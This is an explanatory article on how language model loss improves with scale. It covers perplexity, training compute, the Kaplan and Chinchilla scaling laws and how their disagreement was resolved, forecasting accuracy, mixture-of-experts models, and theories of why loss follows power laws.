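# Why larger language models keep getting better, and whether the trend will plateau

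## What does it mean to scale up a language model, and why is it unlike enlarging ordinary software?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, as do software agents that write code or make purchases for their users. Over the past several years, developers have improved the models largely by scaling, which means repeating much the same procedure with a bigger network, more text for it to learn from, and more computing power. Spending has grown along with the models, so a great deal of money, and most forecasting about AI, now depends on whether the improvement will continue.

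### How a model learns to predict text

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, each a word or part of a word from a fixed list. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, an OpenAI study of how prediction improves with scale, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used a list of 50,257 tokens. Their 16.2 billion words from web pages came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

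To write a reply, the program draws one token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, so a reply of a thousand tokens takes a thousand runs.

The model is a neural network, here a very long series of multiplications and additions that turns the tokens so far into probabilities for the next one. The adjustable numbers in that series are called parameters, and the model's size is how many there are. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion. Programmers write the fairly short code that does the arithmetic, but nobody writes the parameters.

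The parameters are set by a training procedure called pretraining, which Greene (2026) describes in *Compression and Intelligence*. It starts with random parameters, so the first predictions are worthless. The training program takes a passage from a huge body of text and has the network assign a probability to each token, using only the tokens before it. The program then computes the loss, a single number that measures how bad the predictions were. A method called backpropagation calculates how much a slight increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, and the program moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers it, which is called gradient descent. In most of their runs, Kaplan and colleagues took 250,000 of these steps, each using 512 passages of 1,024 tokens. No human has to mark the predictions, because the passage already contains the correct next token.

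### Loss and perplexity

The loss has an exact definition. For a text of $T$ tokens it is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Treat each word as one token, take the first word as the starting text, and suppose that two models, A and B, assign these (invented) probabilities to the words that follow:

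| Text so far | Actual next token | A: probability | A: −ln | B: probability | B: −ln |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| I really | like | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| Average (the loss) | | | 2.30 | | 1.61 |

Perplexity is the number $e$ raised to the power of the loss, which puts the same information on a scale that is easier to interpret. Model A has a perplexity of 10, which means that on average it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Model B gave each correct token twice the probability, so its perplexity is 5. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss, so papers in this literature use "loss", "cross-entropy" and "log-perplexity" for the same quantity.

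Frederick Jelinek and three colleagues at IBM introduced the term "perplexity" in 1977 for speech recognition, according to DoNews' *困惑度，为什么成了衡量RSI进度的“度量衡”？* (2026). At the time, engineers judged the difficulty of a recognition task by its vocabulary size. Jelinek's group pointed out that a thousand-word vocabulary makes for a much easier task if some of the words nearly always follow certain others.

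Loss also measures compression. A coding scheme can give short codes to likely tokens and long codes to unlikely ones, and the shortest possible code for a token of probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. The three words above need about 10 bits with model A's probabilities and about 7 with model B's. Greene points out that pretraining therefore directly optimizes how compactly a model can encode text, which is why researchers use "predictor" and "compressor" almost interchangeably.

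Raschka warns that losses are comparable only on the same text and, ideally, with the same tokenizer, because the loss is an average over tokens and a tokenizer that cuts words into smaller pieces changes those tokens. A low loss also does not directly establish that a model is helpful, safe or good at following instructions.

### Where the computing power goes

Pretraining has a simple price. To process one token, the network does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, so 2 operations per parameter. Backpropagation costs about twice as much again, another 4. Kaplan and colleagues thus arrive at 6 operations per parameter per training token, and the total training compute $C$ for a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens is

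$$C \approx 6ND$$

The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained a model named Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. The rule gives

$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.4 \times 10^{12}) \approx 5.9 \times 10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

A machine doing a million billion operations per second would take almost 19 years to finish this computation, while a thousand of them working together with no loss of efficiency would take about a week.

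The rule is approximate because it leaves out some of the work, such as the part that grows with the length of the passage. For Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, it gives $5.0 \times 10^{23}$, while Hoffmann and colleagues put the figure at $5.76 \times 10^{23}$. Still, it is close enough to show that Gopher and Chinchilla took about the same amount of compute to train. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and more than four times its training text, and it did better across a wide range of tests. Parameter count alone is therefore a poor guide to how far a developer has scaled up a model. Training compute is a better one because it depends on both the size of the network and the amount of text.

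Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and is not yet much of an assistant. Developers then use more computing power for further training, especially reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, often ones that a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer, and the training adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. According to Raschka, pretraining supplies the knowledge, later training lets the model draw on it, and the "harness", the ordinary software around the model, lets the model apply it.

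Running the finished model, called inference, also takes computing power. Inference uses only the 2 operations per parameter, so each token from a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 140 billion operations. That is tiny compared with the computation used in training, but it recurs with every token for every user, and a model that writes out thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers uses far more. Chinchilla would have had to process 4.2 trillion tokens for its users, three times the length of its training text, for inference to use as much computation as training. Developers can also choose to use more computing power at this stage, and longer reasoning often produces better answers from the same parameters.

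### Why a word processor does not improve this way

A word processor running on a computer a thousand times faster will open documents sooner, but it won't start translating them. Somebody would have to decide to offer translation, work out a method and write the code, and each added line would do at most what the programmer intended. Some conventional programs do produce better results on faster hardware. A chess program on faster chips can search more moves ahead and play stronger chess, but it still only plays chess.

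Language models break this pattern because the same training recipe, applied at a larger scale, yields abilities that nobody designed. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) writes that the intelligence of modern AI comes from training a predictor on a very large body of text, a source that is simple but hard to interpret. Modern AI also uses a diverse set of techniques, so from a distance it can look like earlier software, with each technique targeting a specific capability. In Pachocki's account, though, these techniques mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training the predictor.

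Pachocki was arguing that AI companies should use perplexity as a shared measure, and the emphasis on pretraining suits that purpose. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz likes the proposal but objects in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that a measure of pretraining alone misses at least half the picture. His objection is about how much credit each stage of training deserves, and developers don't write abilities by hand in reinforcement learning either.

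The general claim is older than the large models. In March 2019 Rich Sutton, a reinforcement learning researcher, published *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay about seventy years of AI research. Sutton (2019) argued that general methods that use computation win in the end, and by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Chess researchers tried to build human understanding of the game into their programs, but in 1997 a machine that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Twenty years later, search also succeeded at Go, in programs that learned by playing themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that encoded knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, learned networks displaced hand-made detectors of edges and shapes. Each time, Sutton says, the built-in knowledge helped at first, then reached a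 plateau, and eventually held back further progress.

Sutton's essay is only suggestive evidence, because he chose the cases and did not estimate how much a given increase in computation should improve performance. It also concerns search and learning in general and does not discuss language models. Still, it gave researchers a reason to try simply adding computation first.

OpenAI tried it the following year with GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes a "relatively straightforward scaling up" of the approach behind GPT-2, from 1.5 billion parameters to 175 billion, with training on 300 billion tokens. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, with no change to its parameters. It unscrambled words, did three-digit arithmetic and used a made-up word correctly after seeing a definition. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*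 (2021) describes this behaviour as mostly absent in GPT-2. GPT-3 still did badly on some tests of reading comprehension and of whether one sentence follows from another, but the improvement with scale was clear enough, and by early 2022 the largest models of the same general type had passed 500 billion parameters.

Scaling still takes difficult engineering. One participant in the discussions behind *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) likened work on GPT-3 to a large particle accelerator experiment, with separate teams for the algorithms, the computing infrastructure and the search for faults. But this work supports the training run as a whole, and very little of it goes into any one ability. Even the network's layout matters less than a programmer would expect. Kaplan and colleagues found that a network with 6 very wide layers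 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers, after a small correction for the difference in parameter count.

### Three meanings of "plateau"

If language models gain abilities from scale, the worry is that further scaling will stop producing new ones. People who say the models will "plateau" can mean quite different things, and evidence for a plateau in one sense is often not evidence for a plateau in another.

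People who predict a plateau may mean that extra computing power will stop improving the models, so that one trained with ten times the compute predicts text no better than the last. This would be a limit of the training method. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of it among their models, which were small by present standards, though they noted that the loss has to flatten out before it reaches zero.

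Or they may mean that the inputs stop growing. Ten times the compute would still help, but nobody can supply it because chips, electricity, money or text has run short. From outside, this can look as if the recipe has failed. Kaplan and colleagues found that returns diminish when the network grows but the amount of text doesn't, so a developer short of text could be disappointed by its larger models even though the recipe was sound.

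Most people care about whether abilities stop improving, and abilities can improve at a different rate from prediction loss. The loss of OpenAI's base models barely improved between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, and Don't Worry About the Vase attributes nearly all of the company's progress in those years to later training and the shift to reasoning models. Over part of the same period, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on an index of many ability tests rose about 90% faster from April 2024 than before. Someone tracking only the loss in 2025 could reasonably have concluded that progress had plateaued, even though test scores were rising faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculated from OpenAI's data that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before.

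Even the flat stretch is hard to interpret, because OpenAI plotted its losses against dates. Raschka would have liked to see them plotted against training compute. Without that, readers cannot tell whether more compute had stopped helping or OpenAI had not put much more of it into pretraining.

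## How predictable is the improvement?

When researchers plot loss against training compute for a family of similarly trained models, the points usually lie close to a smooth curve. A scaling law is a formula fitted to such points, and researchers use it mainly to estimate how good a model will be before training it. Most scaling laws are built from power laws, in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor multiplies another by a fixed factor. For example, if ten times the compute reduces some error by 10%, another tenfold increase reduces the remaining error by 10%.

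### Kaplan's power laws

Kaplan and colleagues trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. Their parameter counts leave out the embeddings, the table of numbers that represents each token in the vocabulary, a choice that later caused trouble. They found one power law for small networks with ample text, one for large networks with limited text, and one for a limited compute budget divided as well as possible between the two:

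$$L \propto N^{-0.076}, \qquad L \propto D^{-0.095}, \qquad L \propto C^{-0.050}$$

An exponent of 0.050 means that ten times the compute multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05} \approx 0.89$, a fall of about 11%. Ten times the parameters lowers the loss by 16% if text is plentiful, and ten times the text lowers it by 20% if the network is large enough. Compute has the weakest effect because ten times the compute isn't enough to increase both parameters and tokens tenfold. By this law, halving the loss would take $2^{20}$ (about a million) times the compute.

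The trend with compute held over eight orders of magnitude, while the trend with the amount of training text held over little more than two. The laws also applied to text unlike the training data, such as books and Wikipedia articles. The loss on that text was slightly higher, but it fell along with the loss on text like the training data.

Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best model size grows with compute as $C^{0.73}$, which leaves $C^{0.27}$ for text. By this estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.4 times larger on only 1.9 times as much text. "Big models may be more important than big data", they wrote. Developers followed this advice with GPT-3, Gopher and the 530-billion-parameter MT-NLG. The largest of these was about three times the size of the smallest, yet each was trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

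Kaplan and colleagues also noticed that their laws could not all hold forever. If the amount of training text grows as slowly as they recommended, the loss can fall only as about $C^{-0.03}$ under the text law, where $C$ is training compute, but as $C^{-0.05}$ under the compute law. Eventually the compute law predicts a lower loss than the text law allows. They estimated that this happens near a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats per token (nats are the units of loss when it is computed with natural logarithms), and warned that the sizes could be off by a factor of ten either way. The compute at that point is about $8.6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, and Gopher's training run used two thirds of that.

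### Chinchilla and the even split

Hoffmann and colleagues revisited how to divide a compute budget between model size and training data. They estimated the answer in three ways, using over 400 models with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens.

1. They trained networks of each size for four different lengths of time and, at 1,500 levels of compute, picked out whichever run had the lowest loss.
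2. They fixed nine compute budgets and varied the network's size within each. A network that is too small lacks capacity, and one that is too large gets through too little text, so the losses form a valley with the best size at the bottom.
3. They fitted a single formula to all the final losses.

By the three methods' estimates, the best model size grew with compute, $C$, as $C^{0.50}$, $C^{0.49}$ and $C^{0.46}$, well below Kaplan's $C^{0.73}$. With ten times the compute, a developer should make both the network and the training text about three times larger. By the first method's estimates, a network the size of GPT-3 should have been trained on 3.7 trillion tokens, twelve times as many as GPT-3 was.

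Two direct tests favoured the new rule. At $10^{21}$ FLOP, the best model size was about 4.7 billion parameters under Kaplan's law and about 2.9 billion under Chinchilla's. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss. The larger test was Chinchilla itself, which correctly answered 67.6% of the exam-style questions in the MMLU benchmark, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. This test compared only one pair of large runs, with no runs at intermediate scales to check the trend. However, Hoffmann and colleagues found the near-even split again when they repeated the second method on a different web collection and on computer code.

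The formula from the third method has become the standard one:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the irreducible loss, the loss that even an ideal predictor would have because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by the network's finite size, and the third is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. Together they make up the reducible loss. The formula applies when the model trains on each piece of text about once. Repeated text and reinforcement learning require different formulas.

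The best split of a budget follows from a little calculus. Replace $D$ with $C/6N$, differentiate with respect to $N$, and set the result to zero. This gives

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

At the best split, making the network 1% larger lowers the loss by as much as adding 1% more text. If one change would lower the loss more, the developer should move compute towards it. The best size grows as $C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$, so when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are nearly equal, size and text should grow at nearly the same rate.

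### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each training step. Developers usually shrink it towards the end of a run, which lowers the final loss. Kaplan's team used one long schedule for every run, so they measured early losses before the learning rate had shrunk, which made short training look worse than it was.

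The suspicion was reasonable, but it turned out to explain little. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's result and then corrected one thing at a time, over more than 900 training runs. On one of their two datasets, the exponent for the best model size moved like this:

| Setup | Exponent |
|---|---|
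| Kaplan's procedure | 0.84 |
| Count the computation in the last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune learning rate and batch size for each model, without decay | 0.50 |

(The starting point is above 0.73 because Kaplan's team first measured 0.88 and then adjusted it for batch size, the number of tokens in each training step.)

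The last layer turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving this layer out of the count understates the computation by about 10% in the larger of these models and by about 90% in the smallest. The warm-up is the start of training, when the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan's warm-up was so long that small models could reach their ideal stopping point before it ended, and then had to be trained on extra text to complete it. Small models therefore appeared to need more text than they did, which made the need for text seem to grow slowly with compute.

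Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the discrepancy to Kaplan's team leaving embedding parameters out of its counts. They took Chinchilla's formula, subtracted the embedding parameters, restricted it to the model sizes that team had used, and recovered an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five tiny models, the largest with 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

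The two accounts attribute different shares of the error to each cause, and Pearce and Song's experiments were very small. But both found that the learning-rate schedule matters little, and both traced the error to distortions that are large in small networks and shrink as networks grow. These distortions tilted the line at its lower end, and developers then extrapolated it to models a hundred times larger than any Kaplan's team had trained.

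### What a hundred times the compute buys

The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published are $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, they give

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(7\times10^{10})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(1.4\times10^{12})^{0.28}} \approx 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94$$

The reducible loss is about 0.25. For Gopher, the same sum is 0.30, with 0.05 for the network and 0.25 for the text. Gopher's extra parameters lowered the loss by 0.03, but its shortage of text raised it by 0.09.

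Now multiply the compute by a hundred and split the increase evenly, with ten times the parameters and ten times the text. Then do it again, and again:

| Compute | Parameters | Tokens | Network penalty | Text penalty | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.25 | 1.94 |
| 100× | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.12 | 1.81 |
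| 10,000× | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 0.017 | 0.045 | 0.06 | 1.75 |
| 1,000,000× | 70 trillion | 1,400 trillion | 0.008 | 0.024 | 0.03 | 1.72 |

Each hundredfold increase roughly halves the reducible loss. The first removes about 0.12, the second 0.06 and the third 0.03, so returns diminish, with each step costing a hundred times as much as the one before for half the improvement. The improvement doesn't stop at any row, but a developer could easily reach one where it is no longer worth the money.

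The first hundredfold increase in compute reduces the total loss by only 6%, while Kaplan's compute law would give a 21% reduction. Much of the difference arises because Kaplan's law has no floor, $E$, so it treats the whole loss as removable and its curve approaches zero. According to Pearce and Song, the missing floor, the parameter counting and the small models together account for the different compute exponents in the two studies.

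Kaplan and colleagues offered a thought experiment suggesting that the halving matters more than the 6%. If someone adds a string of random tokens to every passage, no model can predict them, so every model's loss rises by the same amount. The percentage differences between models then shrink, even though the models are as good as before. The distance from the floor is therefore the more meaningful measure, and a small fall in total loss could accompany a large gain in quality.

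### The floor is an extrapolation

Researchers can only estimate a model's distance from the floor, because no training run has reached it. They get $E$ by fitting a curve to results from models still some way above the floor and extending it to infinite model size and infinite training text. A lower floor approached slowly can fit those results almost as well as a higher floor approached quickly. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that an error in the fitted floor can also distort the exponents.

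Chinchilla's own data provide an example. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) set out to check the third method. They lacked the raw results, so they recovered 245 of the runs from a published chart, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. After excluding five outliers, they estimated a floor of $E = 1.8172$, with $A = 482.01$ and $\alpha = 0.3478$ for the network penalty and $B = 2085.43$ and $\beta = 0.3658$ for the text penalty.

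Two mistakes affected the original constants. Hoffmann's team had rounded the text exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the text penalty by about 13% for a typical run. Their fitting program had also stopped before it reached the best answer, because they averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, and the smaller values met its stopping condition. One of the original team's lead researchers confirmed this second mistake, which also explained the oddly precise range of 0.454 to 0.455 that they had reported for the size exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs.

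The refit supports Chinchilla's advice. It implies about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the first two methods and with Chinchilla itself, whereas the faulty constants imply about 70. But it changes the worked example. Chinchilla's reducible loss becomes 0.16 instead of 0.25, and a hundred times the compute brings it to 0.07 instead of 0.12. For Chinchilla's total loss, the original formula predicts 1.94 and the refit 1.97, a difference of less than 2%. After the hundredfold increase, the original formula predicts 1.81. The refit's floor is 1.82, so under the refit no amount of compute could reach that loss, even though both formulas describe the same experiments.

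Any argument that language models are close to the limit of predictable text relies on an estimate of this floor. Besiroglu and colleagues give theirs a standard error of 0.03, about a fifth of Chinchilla's reducible loss. Even that standard error assumes that the formula holds far beyond the data.

### Why developers train past the optimum

A compute-optimal model has the lowest loss for a given training budget. That budget excludes the cost of running the model afterwards, which may exceed the cost of training for a company with many users. A smaller model costs less to run per token, so the company may save money overall by training a model below the compute-optimal size on more text to reach the same loss.

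The refitted constants imply that a network with 35 billion parameters, half of Chinchilla's size, would need about 3.6 trillion training tokens to match Chinchilla's loss. That is about 100 tokens per parameter, and the training takes 30% more compute. The smaller model then uses 70 billion operations to process each token for users, instead of 140 billion. After about 2.5 trillion such tokens, it has used less total compute than Chinchilla, including training.

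As a network shrinks, the compute needed to make up for its size with more text rises quickly. At a quarter of Chinchilla's size, matching its loss would take about five times the training compute. At an eighth, no amount of text would be enough, because the loss due to the network's small size alone would exceed Chinchilla's entire reducible loss. Close to the best size, however, the extra compute is small. Kaplan and colleagues calculated from their own laws that a network at 0.6 times the best size needs only about 20% more compute to reach the same loss.

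Small models trained on hundreds or thousands of tokens per parameter are therefore not evidence against the compute-optimal rule, since their developers are minimising a different cost. But they make trends harder to interpret. A company that moves to smaller, longer-trained models may release one with no better loss than its predecessor because it used the extra compute to lower the price per answer.

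### How far the laws have held

The hardest test of a scaling law is to publish a forecast before the training run finishes. The Marin Community, an open research group, did this with its Delphi models. It fitted a law to small runs and forecast the loss of a $10^{23}$ FLOP run with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens. The final loss was within 0.2% of the forecast, according to the Marin Community's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a public description of one of the smaller models. The forecast used 300 times less compute than the run.

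Delphi's forecast was accurate partly because its training recipe has fixed rules for how settings such as the learning rate change with the compute budget, which avoids the uneven tuning that misled Kaplan's team. The formula also matters. *Meta Models* (2026) fitted the plain Chinchilla formula to 81 of the smaller Delphi runs and used it to predict seven larger ones. Its predictions were off by 0.149 nats on average, while the Delphi team's own forecast was off by 0.018. The worked example suggests that a hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than 0.149 nats, though losses on different text are only roughly comparable.

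Other tests also find that the Chinchilla formula predicts well but has slightly the wrong shape. Hoffmann and colleagues had noticed that their best model sizes bent away from a straight power law at high compute, so the true optimum for very large budgets might be smaller than they estimated. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) refitted the Chinchilla runs using only the 221 models with up to 4 billion parameters, then predicted the loss of the 24 larger ones. The power law was off by 1.34% on average, and a formula that lets the curve bend was off by 0.79%. For a model like Chinchilla, an error of 1.34% is more than a tenth of the reducible loss. *Skaling* (2026) compared formulas on several collections of runs. In one collection, the Chinchilla formula's error was three times larger far outside the fitted range than inside it. It was four times larger again when the fit used only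 a thin, L-shaped selection of the runs. A formula that links the network and text penalties, as Kaplan's did, was more accurate in both cases.

Fitting errors can be much larger than these averages. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, applied the standard fitting procedure to four published sets of runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data. They then searched for other constants that matched the runs at least as well, and extended all the curves to 300 times the largest training budget. Depending on the dataset, the fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute they predicted for reaching the same loss. This was partly because the standard procedure had not found the best fit. But in an artificial example, two fits within 1% of the best possible score still differed by a factor of 75.

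This is consistent with Marin's forecast being accurate to 0.2%, because the curve is so flat at large scale that a small error in loss corresponds to a large error in compute. In the worked example, after the first hundredfold increase, a difference of 0.02 nats corresponds to about a threefold difference in compute. Scaling laws therefore predict the loss a run will reach much better than they predict the compute needed to reach a given loss, and forecasts of when progress will become too expensive depend on the second kind of prediction.

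*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) found that, with rigorous tuning, scaling laws hold even for networks of a few million parameters, though extrapolating from them still takes care. Earlier researchers had reported that laws built from small models were unreliable.

The constants in a scaling law depend on the recipe that produced them, so they may not carry over to a new architecture. Many recent large models are mixtures of experts, networks divided into many blocks, or "experts", of which only a few process any given token. Such a model has two sizes, the total number of parameters and the much smaller number active for each token, but the Chinchilla formula includes only one. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) concludes that the laws for ordinary, "dense" networks do not apply to these models. Researchers have responded by adding terms.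 One formula, which *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) compares with its own more elaborate version, keeps Chinchilla's two penalties and adds two more. The first added penalty, $c/(1-S)^{\lambda}$, grows with the sparsity $S$, the fraction of experts left idle. The second, $d/\left((1-S)^{\delta}N^{\gamma}\right)$, makes the effect of sparsity depend on the size of the network, $N$.

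*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) used a formula of this type and found that sparser models reach a lower loss at every compute budget it examined. The best sparse model has more total parameters but fewer active ones. A new architecture can therefore lower the whole curve, which no law fitted to the old architecture could have predicted.

Once researchers have a scaling law for the new architecture, they can make forecasts again. In 2026 Marin published a predicted loss of 2.252 for a $10^{23}$ FLOP run of a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active. Liang (2026) announced in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that the run beat the prediction.

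## Why does the loss fall as a power law?

A scaling law fitted to past training runs doesn't explain why the next run should follow it. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms that would produce a power law. Each would stop working at a different point, so when scaling might stop being worthwhile depends partly on which one is correct. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) describes the origins of the power laws as debated.

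Most of the theories predict an exponent for how fast the reducible loss falls as models grow, but the published exponents differ. Kaplan's law, which has no term for irreducible loss, gives 0.076 for model size, while Chinchilla's formula, which includes such a term, gives about 0.35. A theory that matches one of these exponents will usually not match the other.

### Cutting a smooth surface into smaller pieces

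Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, treated a neural network as a way of approximating a smooth function. Suppose someone has to describe the temperature across a country with a limited list of numbers. They could divide the map into squares and give one temperature for each, and with more squares the errors would shrink. In a space of $d$ dimensions the argument runs as follows:

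1. If $N$ equal cubes fill the space, each has a side of length $s = N^{-1/d}$.
2. With a single value per cube, the error is proportional to $s$. With a sloping straight-line approximation in each cube, it is proportional to $s^2$.
3. Near the right answer the loss grows with the square of the error, so in the sloping case it is proportional to $s^4$.
4. Substituting for $s$ gives

$$L - E \propto N^{-4/d}$$

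The sloping case applies to networks built from a common unit called a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. These networks compute functions made of straight pieces, and more parameters allow more pieces.

Here $d$ is the intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways in which the data vary. A small colour photograph may consist of 3,072 numbers, but realistic photographs fill only a thin, curved surface, called a manifold, in the space of all possible ones. The higher the manifold's dimension, the more pieces a network needs for the same accuracy, and the smaller the exponent.

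Sharma and Kaplan tested this with artificial data whose dimension they could set. They built "teacher" networks with random parameters, whose output depended on between 2 and 19 inputs, and trained "student" networks of many sizes to imitate them. They then estimated $d$ from the distances between neighbouring points in the students' internal activations. This works because in a high-dimensional space, a point's second-nearest neighbour is hardly farther away than its nearest. The estimate closely matched $4/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the measured exponent. When they changed the loss from the square of the error to another power $p$, the exponent changed to about $2p/d$, as the theory predicts. Results from a small image classifier also fitted the theory.

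The theory fits language less well. Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 implies an intrinsic dimension of about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured more than 90 in a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters. This can still be consistent with the theory, because $4/d$ is strictly a lower limit on the exponent and data with special structure could be easier to learn. But Chinchilla's exponent implies a dimension of only about 12, which is even further from the measurement. Sharma and Kaplan's method is also unreliable above about 20 dimensions, and it gave about 7 within a single passage of text, so it isn't clear that text has one intrinsic dimension.

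The same argument works for the amount of data, because the distance from a new example to the nearest training example shrinks as $D^{-1/d}$. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri et al., 2021) calls this kind of improvement resolution-limited and distinguishes it from a steeper kind, which it calls variance-limited. The steeper kind occurs, for example, when a small network has abundant training data. The network's parameters settle near the best values for its size, but they are slightly off because the training set is a random sample. The resulting extra loss falls as $1/D$, whatever the data are. Bahri and colleagues found exponents close to 1 across several architectures and image datasets.

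This steep fall only brings the loss down to the level that the network's size allows. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) found that both kinds of scaling occur together in simpler, linear models. The exponent for the scarce resource depends on the data, while the exponent for the plentiful one is 1. The long, slow curve that matters to developers is therefore the resolution-limited one.

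Bahri and colleagues also found that merging the categories of an image dataset into broader ones left the power law's exponent unchanged, while adding noise to the images changed it a lot. The exponent therefore seems to depend more on the structure of the inputs than on the categories the network has to predict.

### Learning ever rarer patterns

Text also looks like a collection of separate things to know, such as spellings, facts and rules of arithmetic, some of which come up far more often than others. In *Learning Curve Theory* (2021), Marcus Hutter analysed a learner that memorises items and fails on any it has not seen. If the frequencies of the items follow a power law, so does the learner's error. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) points out that researchers studying people doing debugging, assembly and repair work had independently arrived at the same formula.

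Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, extended the idea to neural networks. They assumed that a network's knowledge comes in discrete pieces, that training adds the most frequently useful pieces first, and that the frequencies follow a power law. Suppose each token depends on exactly one pattern, and that pattern number $k$ has the frequency

$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(1+a)}}{\zeta(1+a)}$$

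where $\zeta(1+a)$ is the constant that makes the frequencies add up to 1. A model that has learned the first $n$ patterns still fails on all the rarer ones. If every failure costs the same, its reducible loss is proportional to their combined frequency:

$$\sum_{k>n} p_k \;\approx\; \frac{1}{\zeta(1+a)}\int_n^{\infty} k^{-(1+a)}\,dk \;=\; \frac{n^{-a}}{a\,\zeta(1+a)}$$

This is a power law in $n$ with exponent $a$. Taking $a = 0.5$ for easy arithmetic gives these numbers:

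| Patterns learned | Rarest learned pattern occurs once in | Tokens that need an unlearned pattern | Network size | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,600 tokens | 7.7% | 1× | 1× |
| 10,000 | 2.6 million tokens | 0.77% | 100× | 1,000× |
| 1,000,000 | 2.6 billion tokens | 0.077% | 10,000× | 1,000,000× |

If every pattern takes up the same number of parameters, learning a hundred times as many patterns requires a network a hundred times as large, so the size exponent is $a$. If a pattern must appear some fixed number of times before a model learns it, the text needed to learn $k$ patterns grows faster, as $k^{1+a}$, so the data exponent is only $a/(1+a)$, or one third in this example.

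To check that real training can work this way, Michaud and colleagues built a dataset with 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd. Networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. The loss on any one subtask dropped suddenly, but the drops came at different times, so the average loss followed a smooth power law.

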